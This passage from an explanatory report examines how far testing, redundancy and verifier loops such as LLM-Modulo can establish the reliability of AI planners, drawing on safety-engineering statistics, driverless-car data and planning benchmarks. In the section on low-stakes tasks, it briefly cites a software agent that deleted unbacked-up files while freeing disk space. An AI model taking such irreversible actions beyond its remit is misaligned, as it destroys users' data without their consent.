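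| | 70% of proposals valid | 5% of proposals valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid plans accepted | 6,930 | 495 |
| Invalid plans accepted | 30 | 95 |
| Invalid share of accepted plans | 0.43% | 16% |

The checker is the same in both columns, but the second planner sends it far more invalid plans and far fewer valid ones, so invalid plans make up a larger share of those the checker accepts.

Harder problems can also raise the share of invalid plans among those accepted, even with the same planner. o1-preview solved 97.8% of the small Blocksworld problems and 23.6% of the larger ones. If all its failures had been invalid plans, about 0.02% of the plans accepted by the same checker would have been invalid on the small problems and 3.2% on the larger ones. The checker would probably also make more errors on larger problems, and repeated attempts would give it more invalid plans to accept.

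Very low error rates are hard to reach this way. If 70% of proposals are valid and at most one in a million accepted plans may be invalid, the checker must accept no more than about two of every million invalid plans.

### What a test can establish

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each of n independent trials. The probability that it never fails is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. This drops to 5% when np is about 3. So if a system passes all n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

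| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

A perfect score on 600 planning tasks is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. With one failure in the 600 tasks, that upper bound rises to about 0.8%. Running the same tasks again can reveal inconsistent results, but it doesn't provide 600 new independent problems.

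The relevant sample may also be much smaller than the benchmark. If only 50 of 5,000 test plans involve a situation where someone could be hurt, a perfect score gives an upper bound of only about 6% on the failure rate in those situations. Reporting dangerous errors separately keeps the average from hiding them, but it leaves fewer cases for estimating their rate.

For a system that runs continuously, the trials are hours of operation. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, give the same rule, and 4.6/n for 99% confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years for one system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

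### Butler and Finelli on life-critical software

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, made the classic version of this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that only just met it would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

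Flight software has such strict requirements partly because it acts so often. A controller that receives ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To meet the target for the mission, its failure rate per input has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

The failure rate falls as developers find and fix faults, and testers can use a statistical model to extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to a program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six repairs. The model predicted that the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of these faults alone would take about 340,000 years.

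Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the last faults take a long time to find. Littlewood cites data from large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each appear only once in 5,000 years of running. Each such fault hardly matters alone, but a program may contain many. Littlewood also warns that a repair can introduce a new fault, so a cautious assessor should count only failure-free operation since the last change. An organisation that replaces its language model every few months would have to restart the count each time. The replacement may also be worse at some tasks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was at Blocksworld with random names.

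#### An exception for slow systems

The amount of testing a system needs depends on how many decisions it makes. A planner may produce only one plan a day, and a computer can test decisions much faster than that. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same mission target falls from over a million years to 1.32 years. They set this case aside because few real-time systems work so slowly, but it could apply to a program that checks plans.

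At o1-preview's price of $42 per hundred problems, testing a language model three million times would cost about $1.3 million, and testing it three billion times would cost about $1.3 billion. Newer or smaller models might be cheaper, so a large company could afford to establish a bound of one in a million, at least for a planner that can attempt millions of suitable problems.

The test also needs a way to tell whether each answer is right. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection of failures, because unnoticed ones would make the bound meaningless. For classical planning, VAL could mark millions of answers with little computation. But if VAL can check the plans in the test, it can usually check the plans in use too, so there is no need to estimate how often a heuristic checker fails. For problems without an exact verifier, people or other fallible systems would have to mark the answers,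 and their mistakes would limit what the test could show.

### Why the test has to match the use

The rule of three applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose, for simplicity, that every delivery plan fails in snow, and that a checker accepts one in five of these plans but is always right about plans in ordinary weather. If snow affects one plan in 1,000 during testing, the checker is wrong about 0.02% of plans. A test of 1,000 plans would include about one affected by snow, and the checker would probably pass. In a winter when snow affects one plan in 20, the same checker would be wrong about 1% of plans.

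Ladkin and Littlewood give examples of how much a small difference in inputs can matter. In some critical software, an unusual combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. Operating records may never include that combination, because users had no reason to enter it. If it occurs in a new installation, the software stops performing its safety function, even though all other inputs are the same as before.

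In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working. No record of normal operation, however long, would have revealed this dependency if the signal had always been available.

The same paper describes a customer who wants to use an operating system in safety-critical equipment and has records of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the inference that the system is reliable enough. They argue that this inference requires future inputs to have the same distribution as past ones, and that a complete sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown will almost never occur twice.

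That seems too strict if it means that the same inputs must recur. A random sample can represent a population without containing every member, as in an opinion poll. But the sample must come from the population of interest, and nobody can sample next year's planning problems. Even superficial changes can affect language models, which scored lower when names were scrambled.

A test can also be too pessimistic when it differs from the intended use. *Humanity's First Exam* may overstate the errors that a user with easier questions would see. Without knowing how the test differs from the intended use, a user can't tell whether to raise or lower the error estimate.

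### Where the argument holds

High accuracy is not enough when the required bound is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, because no feasible test could establish that bound before the system enters service. For a bound of one failure in 100 trials, about 300 failure-free trials are enough at 95% confidence, provided that they represent the intended use and are marked correctly.

Testing can sometimes also show that a system meets an intermediate reliability target. Engineers need to run 46,000 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the Sizewell B software after the regulator had licensed it.

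A large, representative test that measures dangerous failures separately can support a modest bound on their rate. It is therefore too broad to say that accuracy alone never supports safety-critical use. Public benchmark scores rarely provide such evidence, however, because they combine different kinds of error and the benchmark tasks are seldom a sample of the intended use.

### Human experts make mistakes too

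Nobody has proved that air traffic controllers or surgeons always make valid plans, so demanding proof from a machine may seem like a double standard. Safety engineers assume high failure rates for people. HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, assumes in its guidance for chemical plants that an operator will fail to take the correct action one in every ten times it is needed. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, the assumed rate may fall to one in 100, but no lower.

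If a plant's safety analysis assumes that a person doing a check fails once in 100 times, a language model that takes over the check should have to meet only that standard. A few hundred representative trials could provide evidence that it does. Keeping a less reliable person in the role because the model hasn't been proved correct would make the plant more dangerous.

But the HSE figures also show why chemical plants don't rely on operators alone. They have automatic systems that shut down equipment when it leaves its safe limits, and those systems have much stricter targets. A model that matches a good operator can replace the operator's contribution, but not these automatic systems.

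Copies of a model can also fail together. A thousand operators probably don't all have the same weakness, but if 1,000 plants use the same model as a checker, one unusual situation could cause it to fail at every plant where that situation arises. Even if the model's average failure rate is no higher than the operators', the largest accident or series of accidents could be worse.

### What driverless cars show

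Large fleets can gather evidence that no laboratory test could. In September 2026, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, published results for more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 crashes instead of an expected 1,026.

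Those figures come from the company, but independent research points the same way. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

This is strong evidence that a system without a proof of correctness can be safer than people at a task that sometimes kills. Driving data can show this partly because the failure rate to beat is fairly high. The expected 1,026 injury crashes amount to one in about 260,000 miles, so 270 million miles are enough for a reliable comparison. The trials are also journeys in real traffic, and a crash that injures someone is hard to miss.

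Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles on American roads. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without any deaths, the rule of three would bound its death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is barely enough to show that it was no worse than average. At an average speed of 20 miles per hour, that distance takes 13.5 million hours, so the same record would bound the failure rate at about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 200 times the aviation limit for catastrophic failures.

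The results also apply only to the places where the cars drive. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so their record is not evidence of how they would perform on an unmapped mountain road.

The number of accidents can grow even when the accident rate is low. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, although the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. If the cars replaced human drivers who would have crashed more often, the city's total number of crashes could still have fallen.

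Fleet evidence also comes only after deployment, so a company needs another way to justify the first journeys. Waymo describes its crash data as "retrospective validation" and uses other methods to judge whether its cars are ready. A company with a new AI planner could similarly start where mistakes do little harm and expand as evidence accumulates. It would have to look for failures actively, because an invalid plan that causes no accident may never appear in the records.

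### Several checkers instead of one

Engineers often protect aircraft and factories with redundant equipment. If two components fail independently, each once in 1,000 demands, both will fail on the same demand once in a million. The same calculation applies to several AI checkers, or to versions of a program written by different teams, only if their failures are also independent.

Butler and Finelli show how much the reliability of majority voting between program versions depends on their errors being independent. Suppose three versions vote on each decision, and each is wrong once in a million decisions. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong at the same time in about three decisions in a trillion. At one decision a second, the probability of a wrong majority during an hour is about one in 100 million. If the versions always fail on the same inputs, that probability is 0.36%,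 more than 300,000 times as high.

It is reasonable to assume that hardware faults are independent when components have separate power supplies and casings, but nothing comparable keeps two programmers who work from the same specification from making the same mistake. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of the inputs, but they failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

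Programmers make similar mistakes, but Littlewood explains that programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even if the teams don't influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of plans are difficult, and two checkers each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a difficult plan and are always right about the rest. Each checker is wrong about 0.1% of all plans. If their errors were independent across all plans, both would be wrong about one plan in a million. Instead, both are wrong about 1% of the difficult plans, which is one plan in 10,000.

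Testing can't easily show that two versions almost never fail together, because measuring the rate of joint failures takes as long as testing a single system to the same standard. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail about once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. They might then assume the versions fail independently and calculate a risk hundreds of times too low.

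Littlewood notes that using several redundant versions has consistently improved reliability in experiments, but that nobody can say by how much in a particular case. The same difficulty arises with language models. Kohli found that nine language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes.

A more promising arrangement pairs a complex system with a simple one. Sizewell B's protection software has about 100,000 lines of code, and its backup is a hard-wired system that may be simple enough for engineers to prove correct. Suppose the software fails once in 10,000 demands, and the backup has a one in 100 chance of containing a design flaw. If the two are independent, Littlewood calculates that the chance of both failing on a given demand is one in a million, even on the pessimistic assumption that a flawed backup always fails when the software does.

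This calculation also assumes independence, in this case between the software's failures and whether the backup has a flaw. Littlewood considers this more plausible than assuming that two complex programs fail on different inputs. This is a reason to pair a language model with a small exact verifier rather than a second language model.

### When the stakes are low

Many plans don't need a strict limit on failures. If a language model plans a museum visit badly, the visitor can change the plan. The aviation rules also set no limit on failures that don't affect safety, such as those of the in-flight entertainment system. For tasks like these, ordinary accuracy may be enough, and using an exact verifier could take more effort than fixing the mistakes it would prevent.

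Someone has to judge the stakes correctly before the plan runs, which can be difficult. Weld and Etzioni's software agent, for example, deleted files that had no backup while freeing disk space, a task that sounds reversible. The stakes may also change when a planner takes on a new kind of task. A planner that starts with book deliveries and later handles medicines needs a new assessment, even if its accuracy stays the same.

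### Proof and residual risk

Formal verification doesn't eliminate the risk either. A proof can contain a mistake, and Littlewood adds that even a correct proof doesn't help if the specification doesn't capture what the engineers need. Butler and Finelli concede that no experiment can show whether formal verification or redundancy is more reliable at the strictest targets. Anyone who prefers a sound verifier for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is therefore relying on an argument about how it works rather than a measured failure rate.

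The risk that a replay program is flawed doesn't accumulate in the same way as a heuristic checker's errors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program has a flaw that could make it accept an invalid plan. If it has no such flaw, it will never accept one, so the chance that it ever does is at most 1%, however many plans it checks. A heuristic checker that has an independent one-in-a-million chance of accepting each invalid plan has about a 63% chance of accepting at least one after checking a million invalid plans.

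## Pairing a plan generator with a verifier

A language model can write plans but can't guarantee that they are correct, so it can be paired with a replay program, which checks plans but can't write them. The model proposes a plan, the program checks it, and the model tries again after each rejection. Kambhampati and colleagues call their version of this design LLM-Modulo. They proposed it for models that planned badly, but it works the same way with better ones.

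### How LLM-Modulo works

The system goes through these steps:

1. The language model receives the specification and writes a plan.
2. A translator, often a language model itself, converts the plan into the format that each checker needs. VAL needs a list of PDDL actions, for example, while another checker might need a timeline.
3. "Hard" critics check whether the plan is correct. "Soft" critics, which may be language models, judge matters such as style.
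4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a single prompt, and the language model writes a new plan.
6. The system gives up after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose the model's first delivery plan has the truck drive to Lille before loading the red package. The replay critic rejects it and reports that load(red, Paris) requires the truck to be in Paris. The second plan corrects this but loads the solvent in Lille before unloading the food. The replay critic accepts that plan, and a separate critic for the solvent rule rejects it. The third plan passes both checks, so the system returns it. A soft critic's feedback about the route could influence a new prompt, but it would not block a plan that all the hard critics had accepted.

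Feedback can be a bare "try again", the first error, a list of every error or a suggested repair. If the model keeps repeating itself, the controller can also prompt it for a different kind of plan.

People help write the domain model and fill gaps in the specification, but they take no part in the generate-and-verify loop. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that reading every failed plan would take too long, and that someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer. They compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unconscious cues.

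### What the loop guarantees

Let the hard critics be V₁, …, Vₘ, and let Rᵢ be the requirement that Vᵢ checks. The system returns a plan only if every Vᵢ accepts it. If every Vᵢ is sound, every returned plan meets R₁, …, Rₘ. If those requirements make up the whole specification, every returned plan is also valid.

The argument doesn't depend on the language model, so the guarantee is the same for a good model, a bad one or a program that writes random actions. The guarantee fails if any critic is unsound or if any requirement has no critic to check it.

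Translation is another weak point, because the critics check the translated plan. If the translator swaps two actions, the critics may accept a plan that the model never wrote. Such changes caused the false acceptances in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest checking the syntax of translations, but a plan with swapped actions can still be syntactically valid. It is safer to give all the critics the same translation and execute exactly that version.

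The loop is not complete, because the model may never propose a valid plan. If each attempt independently has a probability p of being valid, the probability of at least one valid plan in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For 15 attempts, that is 79% if p is 10%, but only 1.5% if p is 0.1%. The loop also fails when the goal is impossible, so the user can't tell from a failure whether the goal is impossible or just hard for the model.

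### Results from 2023 and 2024

In early experiments with VAL as the critic, Kambhampati's group raised the success rate to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds and to 70% in a logistics domain. In Blocksworld with misleading names, the success rate reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan. The few plans the system returned had all passed VAL.

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on travel and scheduling problems written in ordinary English. The system had up to ten rounds for each problem:

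| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in the loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries with a budget | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trips through several cities | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends around a city | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The loop improved every result but helped much less with the hardest problems. For trips through ten cities, GPT-4o went from solving none of the 200 problems to solving six. All these models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current models would achieve.

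Gundawar and colleagues describe every plan that the system returned as guaranteed correct, but this guarantee depends on the correctness of their critics, which they took from the benchmarks' marking code. The same code both selected the plans and marked them, so a mistake in it could let an invalid plan through and then count it as a success.

The researchers did find that the marking code for calendar scheduling rejected some meeting times that would have worked, because it assumed that each problem had a single right answer. They corrected it. In the task of planning meetings with friends, the goal was to meet as many friends as possible, but the critic checked only that each meeting was possible, so its approval did not show that a plan reached the maximum.

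### Does the feedback help?

The loop gives the model more attempts, a verifier to pick out a correct one, and information about what went wrong. Stechly and colleagues separated these contributions by testing GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. One domain was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic to make 24. The table shows the share of problems solved:

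| Method | Blocksworld | Blocksworld, changed names | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 criticises its own answers | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Sound verifier, feedback only says "wrong" | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| Sound verifier, feedback on the first error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| Sound verifier, 15 separate attempts, no feedback | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
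| Sound verifier, 25 separate attempts, no feedback | 72% | 14% | 44% | 42% |

In the separate attempts, GPT-4 received the same prompt each time and saw none of its earlier failures. In three of the four domains, making 25 separate attempts worked at least as well as giving GPT-4 feedback on the first error. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from making enough guesses and having a sound verifier.

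That conclusion fits Blocksworld less well. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 68% without feedback and 87% with feedback on the first error. Feedback accounts for about 19 of the 47 percentage points gained over a single attempt. Raising the number of attempts to 25 without feedback gave 72%. Feedback listing every error gave 83% with 15 attempts, so the extra detail did not help.

Extra attempts helped little without a verifier. When the researchers took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Blocksworld problems, barely more than with one attempt.

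The results also show that some problems were much harder for GPT-4 than others. If it had a 40% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem on every attempt, 15 attempts would have solved almost all of them, since 0.6¹⁵ is about 0.0005. Instead, 32 of the 100 remained unsolved. GPT-4 must have had almost no chance on many of these, so running the loop for longer would have solved few more.

Attempts without feedback use less compute than the same number of rounds with feedback. With feedback, each prompt contains all the earlier plans and criticisms, so the total amount of text grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. Attempts without feedback can also run in parallel.

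Gundawar and colleagues also tried deleting options that the critics had ruled out, such as a hotel that required a longer stay, from the list in the next prompt. The model could then no longer repeat the mistake, even if it would have used written feedback poorly. In a separate test on travel itineraries, deleting these options raised GPT-4o's success rate from 21% to 36%.

### A better generator in the same loop

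In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview in the loop. They allowed up to ten rounds and stopped earlier once the gains levelled off. The costs below are for whole test sets, and the last two columns divide them by the number of problems solved:

| Test set | Solved alone | Solved in the loop | Total cost alone | Total cost in the loop | Cost per solution alone | Cost per solution in the loop |
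|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, long plans (110) | 26 | 108 | $52 | $139 | $2.00 | $1.29 |
| Sokoban (55) | 7 | 24 | $43 | $203 | $6.13 | $8.47 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points (50) | 32 | 47 | $27 | $56 | $0.83 | $1.19 |
| Travel itineraries (180) | 18 | 117 | $68 | $432 | $3.79 | $3.69 |
| Trips through ten cities (200) | 8 | 31 | $131 | $535 | $16.41 | $17.27 |

The total cost rose as much as sixfold, but the cost per solution changed far less, and in Blocksworld it fell by a third. The loop also removed the need to work out which of o1-preview's answers were right.

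A cheap model given more attempts can sometimes match an expensive one. On calendar scheduling, o1-mini solved 94% of problems in one attempt for $2.70. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, solved 97% for $2.48 in a loop of up to 50 rounds, and a verifier checked every answer before the loop returned it. This works only if the weaker model has a reasonable chance of eventually finding a solution.

Models that reason at length can waste a lot of computation after an early mistake. *interwhen* (2026) describes a system that checks intermediate steps, such as moves in a maze, while the model is still reasoning. When a verifier detects an error, the system discards what the model has written since the last branching point and resumes from there with feedback. If a verifier lacks the information for a check, it returns "unknown".

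### What a flawed checker does to the loop

When a generator and a checker run in a loop, false acceptances do more damage than false rejections, because the system stops at the first plan the checker accepts. Each additional attempt is another chance for the checker to accept an invalid plan.

Stroebl and colleagues analysed the problem for computer programs that have to pass unit tests. Suppose that, for a given task, each attempt is correct with probability r, and the checker accepts every correct attempt and accepts a wrong one with probability α. An accepted answer is then correct with probability r / (r + (1 − r)α). This formula does not include the number of attempts, so trying again cannot make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

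Over a mixture of tasks, reliability gets worse with more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to the results of Llama 3.1 8B on a coding benchmark. In this model, 58% of the tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program on each attempt, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Those figures imply the following results:

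| Attempts allowed | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

The model usually solves the easy tasks on the first attempt, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks, where wrong programs are common. By the third attempt, the loop is more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one.

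Success therefore cannot exceed about 72% here, however much computation the user adds. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt would do better without retries. A sound verifier would eliminate the wrong answers in the table, and the share of correct ones would approach 100% as attempts continued.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the good a correct one does. If the two are equal, the best number is two. If the harm is ten times as large, even one attempt has a negative expected value, because 0.559 − 10 × 0.110 is about −0.54. Stroebl and colleagues calculated that at this ratio the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models they tested.

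These numbers come from coding tasks, and the rate of false acceptances for plans could be higher or lower. The upper limit on success also applies to plans if the attempts are independent and the checker sometimes accepts invalid plans, as GPT-4 did when it checked its own Blocksworld plans. Feedback could raise the limit by improving later plans, but it could also lead the model to write invalid plans that the checker accepts.

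### Training with a verifier

The verifier can also be used in training, so that the model writes better plans from the start. Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, present a method called PDDL-Instruct. It has two phases:

1. The model studies valid and invalid plans with explanations of why each action works or fails.
2. The model writes its own plans, including the state before and after every action. VAL checks each step, and the training adjusts the model to correct its reasoning and then its final plans. The model goes through up to 15 rounds of this feedback.

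The researchers then tested the model on 100 new problems in each domain. VAL marked the plans but gave the model no feedback:

| Domain | Llama-3 8B before training | After training, VAL said only "valid" or "invalid" | After training, VAL explained the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Blocksworld, changed names | 1% | 49% | 64% |
| Logistics | 11% | 72% | 79% |

Detailed feedback during training helped most in the domain with changed names, where it added 15 percentage points. In Stechly and colleagues' experiments, detailed feedback in the prompt made no difference in that domain. One possible reason is that training can change how the model handles every later problem, while feedback in a prompt affects only the current one. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

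When the trained model works alone, its plans are unverified. VAL checked the plans it wrote during training, but those checks don't guarantee that a new plan is valid, and the model produced no valid plan for 63 of the 300 test problems. The model also writes out the states between its actions, which makes its output look like a replay of the plan, but those states can be wrong.

Verma and colleagues recommend combining the trained model with LLM-Modulo. The verifier then guarantees that accepted plans meet the specification, and training reduces the number of attempts needed to produce one. If all logistics problems were equally hard, raising the success rate from 11% to 79% would cut the average number of attempts from about nine to about 1.3.

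### Using a classical planner instead

If the specification is already in PDDL, the user can give it directly to a classical planner. In Valmeekam and colleagues' tests, Fast Downward ran on a personal computer at almost no cost and solved the small Blocksworld problems more than 300 times as fast as o1-preview. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that when a classical planner can solve a problem, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient than their loop.

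Language models have since caught up with classical planners in the number of problems they solve, but they need far more computing resources. In Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, each planner ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory, whereas the language model DeepSeek-R1 needed more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. Some classical planners can also guarantee a shortest plan or establish that no plan exists, which LLM-Modulo can't do if its verifier only replays plans.

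A language model can still help by translating a request in English into PDDL. In *SokoBench* (2026), the model writes the details of each Sokoban puzzle, and a classical planner solves it using a domain file that people have already written and checked. The system gives up after three failed attempts, and it was considerably slower than letting the model reason alone. The planner also solves whatever puzzle the model has written down, so its answer is reliable only if the translation is correct.

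Kambhampati and colleagues object to using language models only to translate problems for a planner, because the planner's input language then limits which problems the system can handle. A checker is often easier to extend than a planner. To enforce a limit on driving hours, a programmer can add a critic that sums the driving times in a finished plan. The existing critics don't change, and the language model needs only a new line in its prompt. A planner that doesn't support durations would need a different search method.

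LLM-Modulo is a better choice when a program can check the requirements but no available planner can use them to search for a plan. Travel itineraries, which combine budgets, opening times and hotel rules, are a good example. For a standard delivery problem that a planner solves in a second, a language model adds only cost and delay.

PDDL can describe some problems that are too large for a classical planner to solve. For these, it makes sense to try both a language model and a planner. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner Scorpion Maidu did well in different domains. Choosing the better of the two for each domain would have solved 279 of the 360 tasks, 34 more than Gemini alone. Running both on every task would have solved at least as many, and VAL can check the plans from either source.

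The language model can also replace just one part of a planner. In the robot experiments of *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (2025), the rest of the planning system checks the model's proposals and prompts it again when they fail.

#### Proofs that guide the search

A newer approach uses the language model before any planning starts. Many classical planners rely on a *heuristic*, a formula that estimates how many actions remain before the goal. A search method called A* adds this estimate to the number of actions taken so far and explores the states with the lowest total first. If the estimate is never too high, A* is certain to find a shortest plan when one exists. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write such heuristics along with proofs that they never overestimate.

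For example, in the lift domain Miconic, the estimate is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number in the lift, and F is the number of other floors the lift must visit to pick up or drop off passengers. If the lift is on floor 1 and two people on floor 3 want to go to floor 5, the estimate is 2 × 2 + 0 + 2 = 6. The shortest plan also has six actions, because the lift moves twice and each passenger gets in and out.

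The proof has to establish two facts:

- The estimate is zero whenever the goal holds.
- No single action lowers the estimate by more than one.

A plan with n actions can then lower the estimate by at most n. Since the estimate ends at zero, it can't have started above n, so it never exceeds the length of the shortest plan.

The model revises its heuristic and proof until Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts them. An automated controller rejects proofs that add axioms or use commands that skip a step. This loop of proposals and checks runs once for each domain instead of once for each plan. The finished planner doesn't call the language model.

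GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic with a valid proof for all 13 domains in the study. The resulting planner found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner of this kind. On 270 tasks from three new domains, the new planner found 67 shortest plans and Scorpion found 51.

The proofs rely on assumptions about each domain, for example that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions on every new task and does not use the heuristic if any fails. One check exposed an error in the competition's files, which marked a tile as empty although a robot was standing on it. The proofs don't cover impossible tasks, so a search that finds no plan is not a certified proof that none exists.

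*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) extends the idea to programs meant to solve every task in a domain, and an external proof checker again provides the guarantee. Writing a proof takes more work than checking one plan, so the approach is better suited to a depot that plans similar deliveries every day than to a single unusual job.

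## What a verdict of "valid" depends on

A plan that passes a sound verifier meets its specification, but it does what its user wants only if four links also hold:

1. The request covers everything the user cares about.
2. The formal specification means the same as the request.
3. The domain model matches the world.
4. The verifier's code follows the definition of a valid plan.

The request can leave out something obvious. *As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a system that lets farmers give a robot orders in ordinary English. One farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds, his rough estimate of the field's length. The field measured about 285 by 275 feet, so a robot that followed the request exactly would have driven off the end.

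Translating a rule into a formula can lose part of its meaning. In a test in *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one rule required that the cook be given at least one snack during cooking. A language model translated it as F(snack_given), which requires only that a snack be given at some point. A plan that serves the snack after the washing-up satisfies the formula but not the rule.

A domain model can omit a physical fact. In the planning domain Floor Tile, robots paint a floor and can normally move only onto clear tiles. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) removed the facts about which tiles are clear. This simplification was reasonable for an experiment that tested translation, but it would allow a plan that sends two robots onto the same tile.

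A bug in the verifier's code can make a verdict of "valid" wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich found that VAL could mistake the fact P(O, AOB) for P(OA, OB), apparently because both become POAOB when the names are run together. In the same way, an action that requires at(car, Goa) could pass because at(cargo, A) is true.

The chance that at least one of the four links fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄, whether or not the failures are independent, and at least the largest of the four. Proving the verifier's code correct therefore does little to help a user whose requests are often mistranslated.

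### How often models translate correctly

In their survey, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making AI agents safe. Their main evidence is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct on one benchmark, meaning they described the intended problem. Those figures come from a 2024 study by Zuo and colleagues, in which GPT-4o scored 24.8% without any examples and Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after extra training on the task. Both models date from 2024.

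Each model received a domain file and an English description of an initial state and a goal, and had to write the PDDL problem file. Many different files can describe the same problem, so comparing the text would not work. Zuo and colleagues wrote a program that compares the meaning:

1. It turns each file into a graph that connects objects to the facts about them.
2. It adds to each goal every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
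3. It checks whether renaming the objects can turn one graph into the other.

For example, if there are only two blocks and the goal is b1 on b2, then b2 must be on the table and the robot's hand empty, so a file that lists those extra facts is equivalent to one that doesn't. The researchers proved that the comparison gives the right answer under their definition of equivalence.

Of GPT-4o's files, 96.1% were readable PDDL and 94.4% were solvable. About 70% of its files described a solvable problem that did not match the request. A planner could find a plan for such a file, and VAL would be right to accept that plan. Earlier evaluations that tested only whether a planner could solve the file would have counted these files as successes.

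The headline figure makes some of the errors look more serious than they were. The Blocksworld and Gripper domains in the test did not use object types, but the models kept adding them, probably because their training data included typed versions. The models' scores rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored types.

Newer models do much better on a narrower task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals written by video game testers. All six were right more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. These models had to translate only the goal, whereas those in the 2024 study also had to describe the initial state, so the difference in scores may partly reflect the easier task. The newer results are still a good reason not to treat the survey's range as the current state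 of the art.

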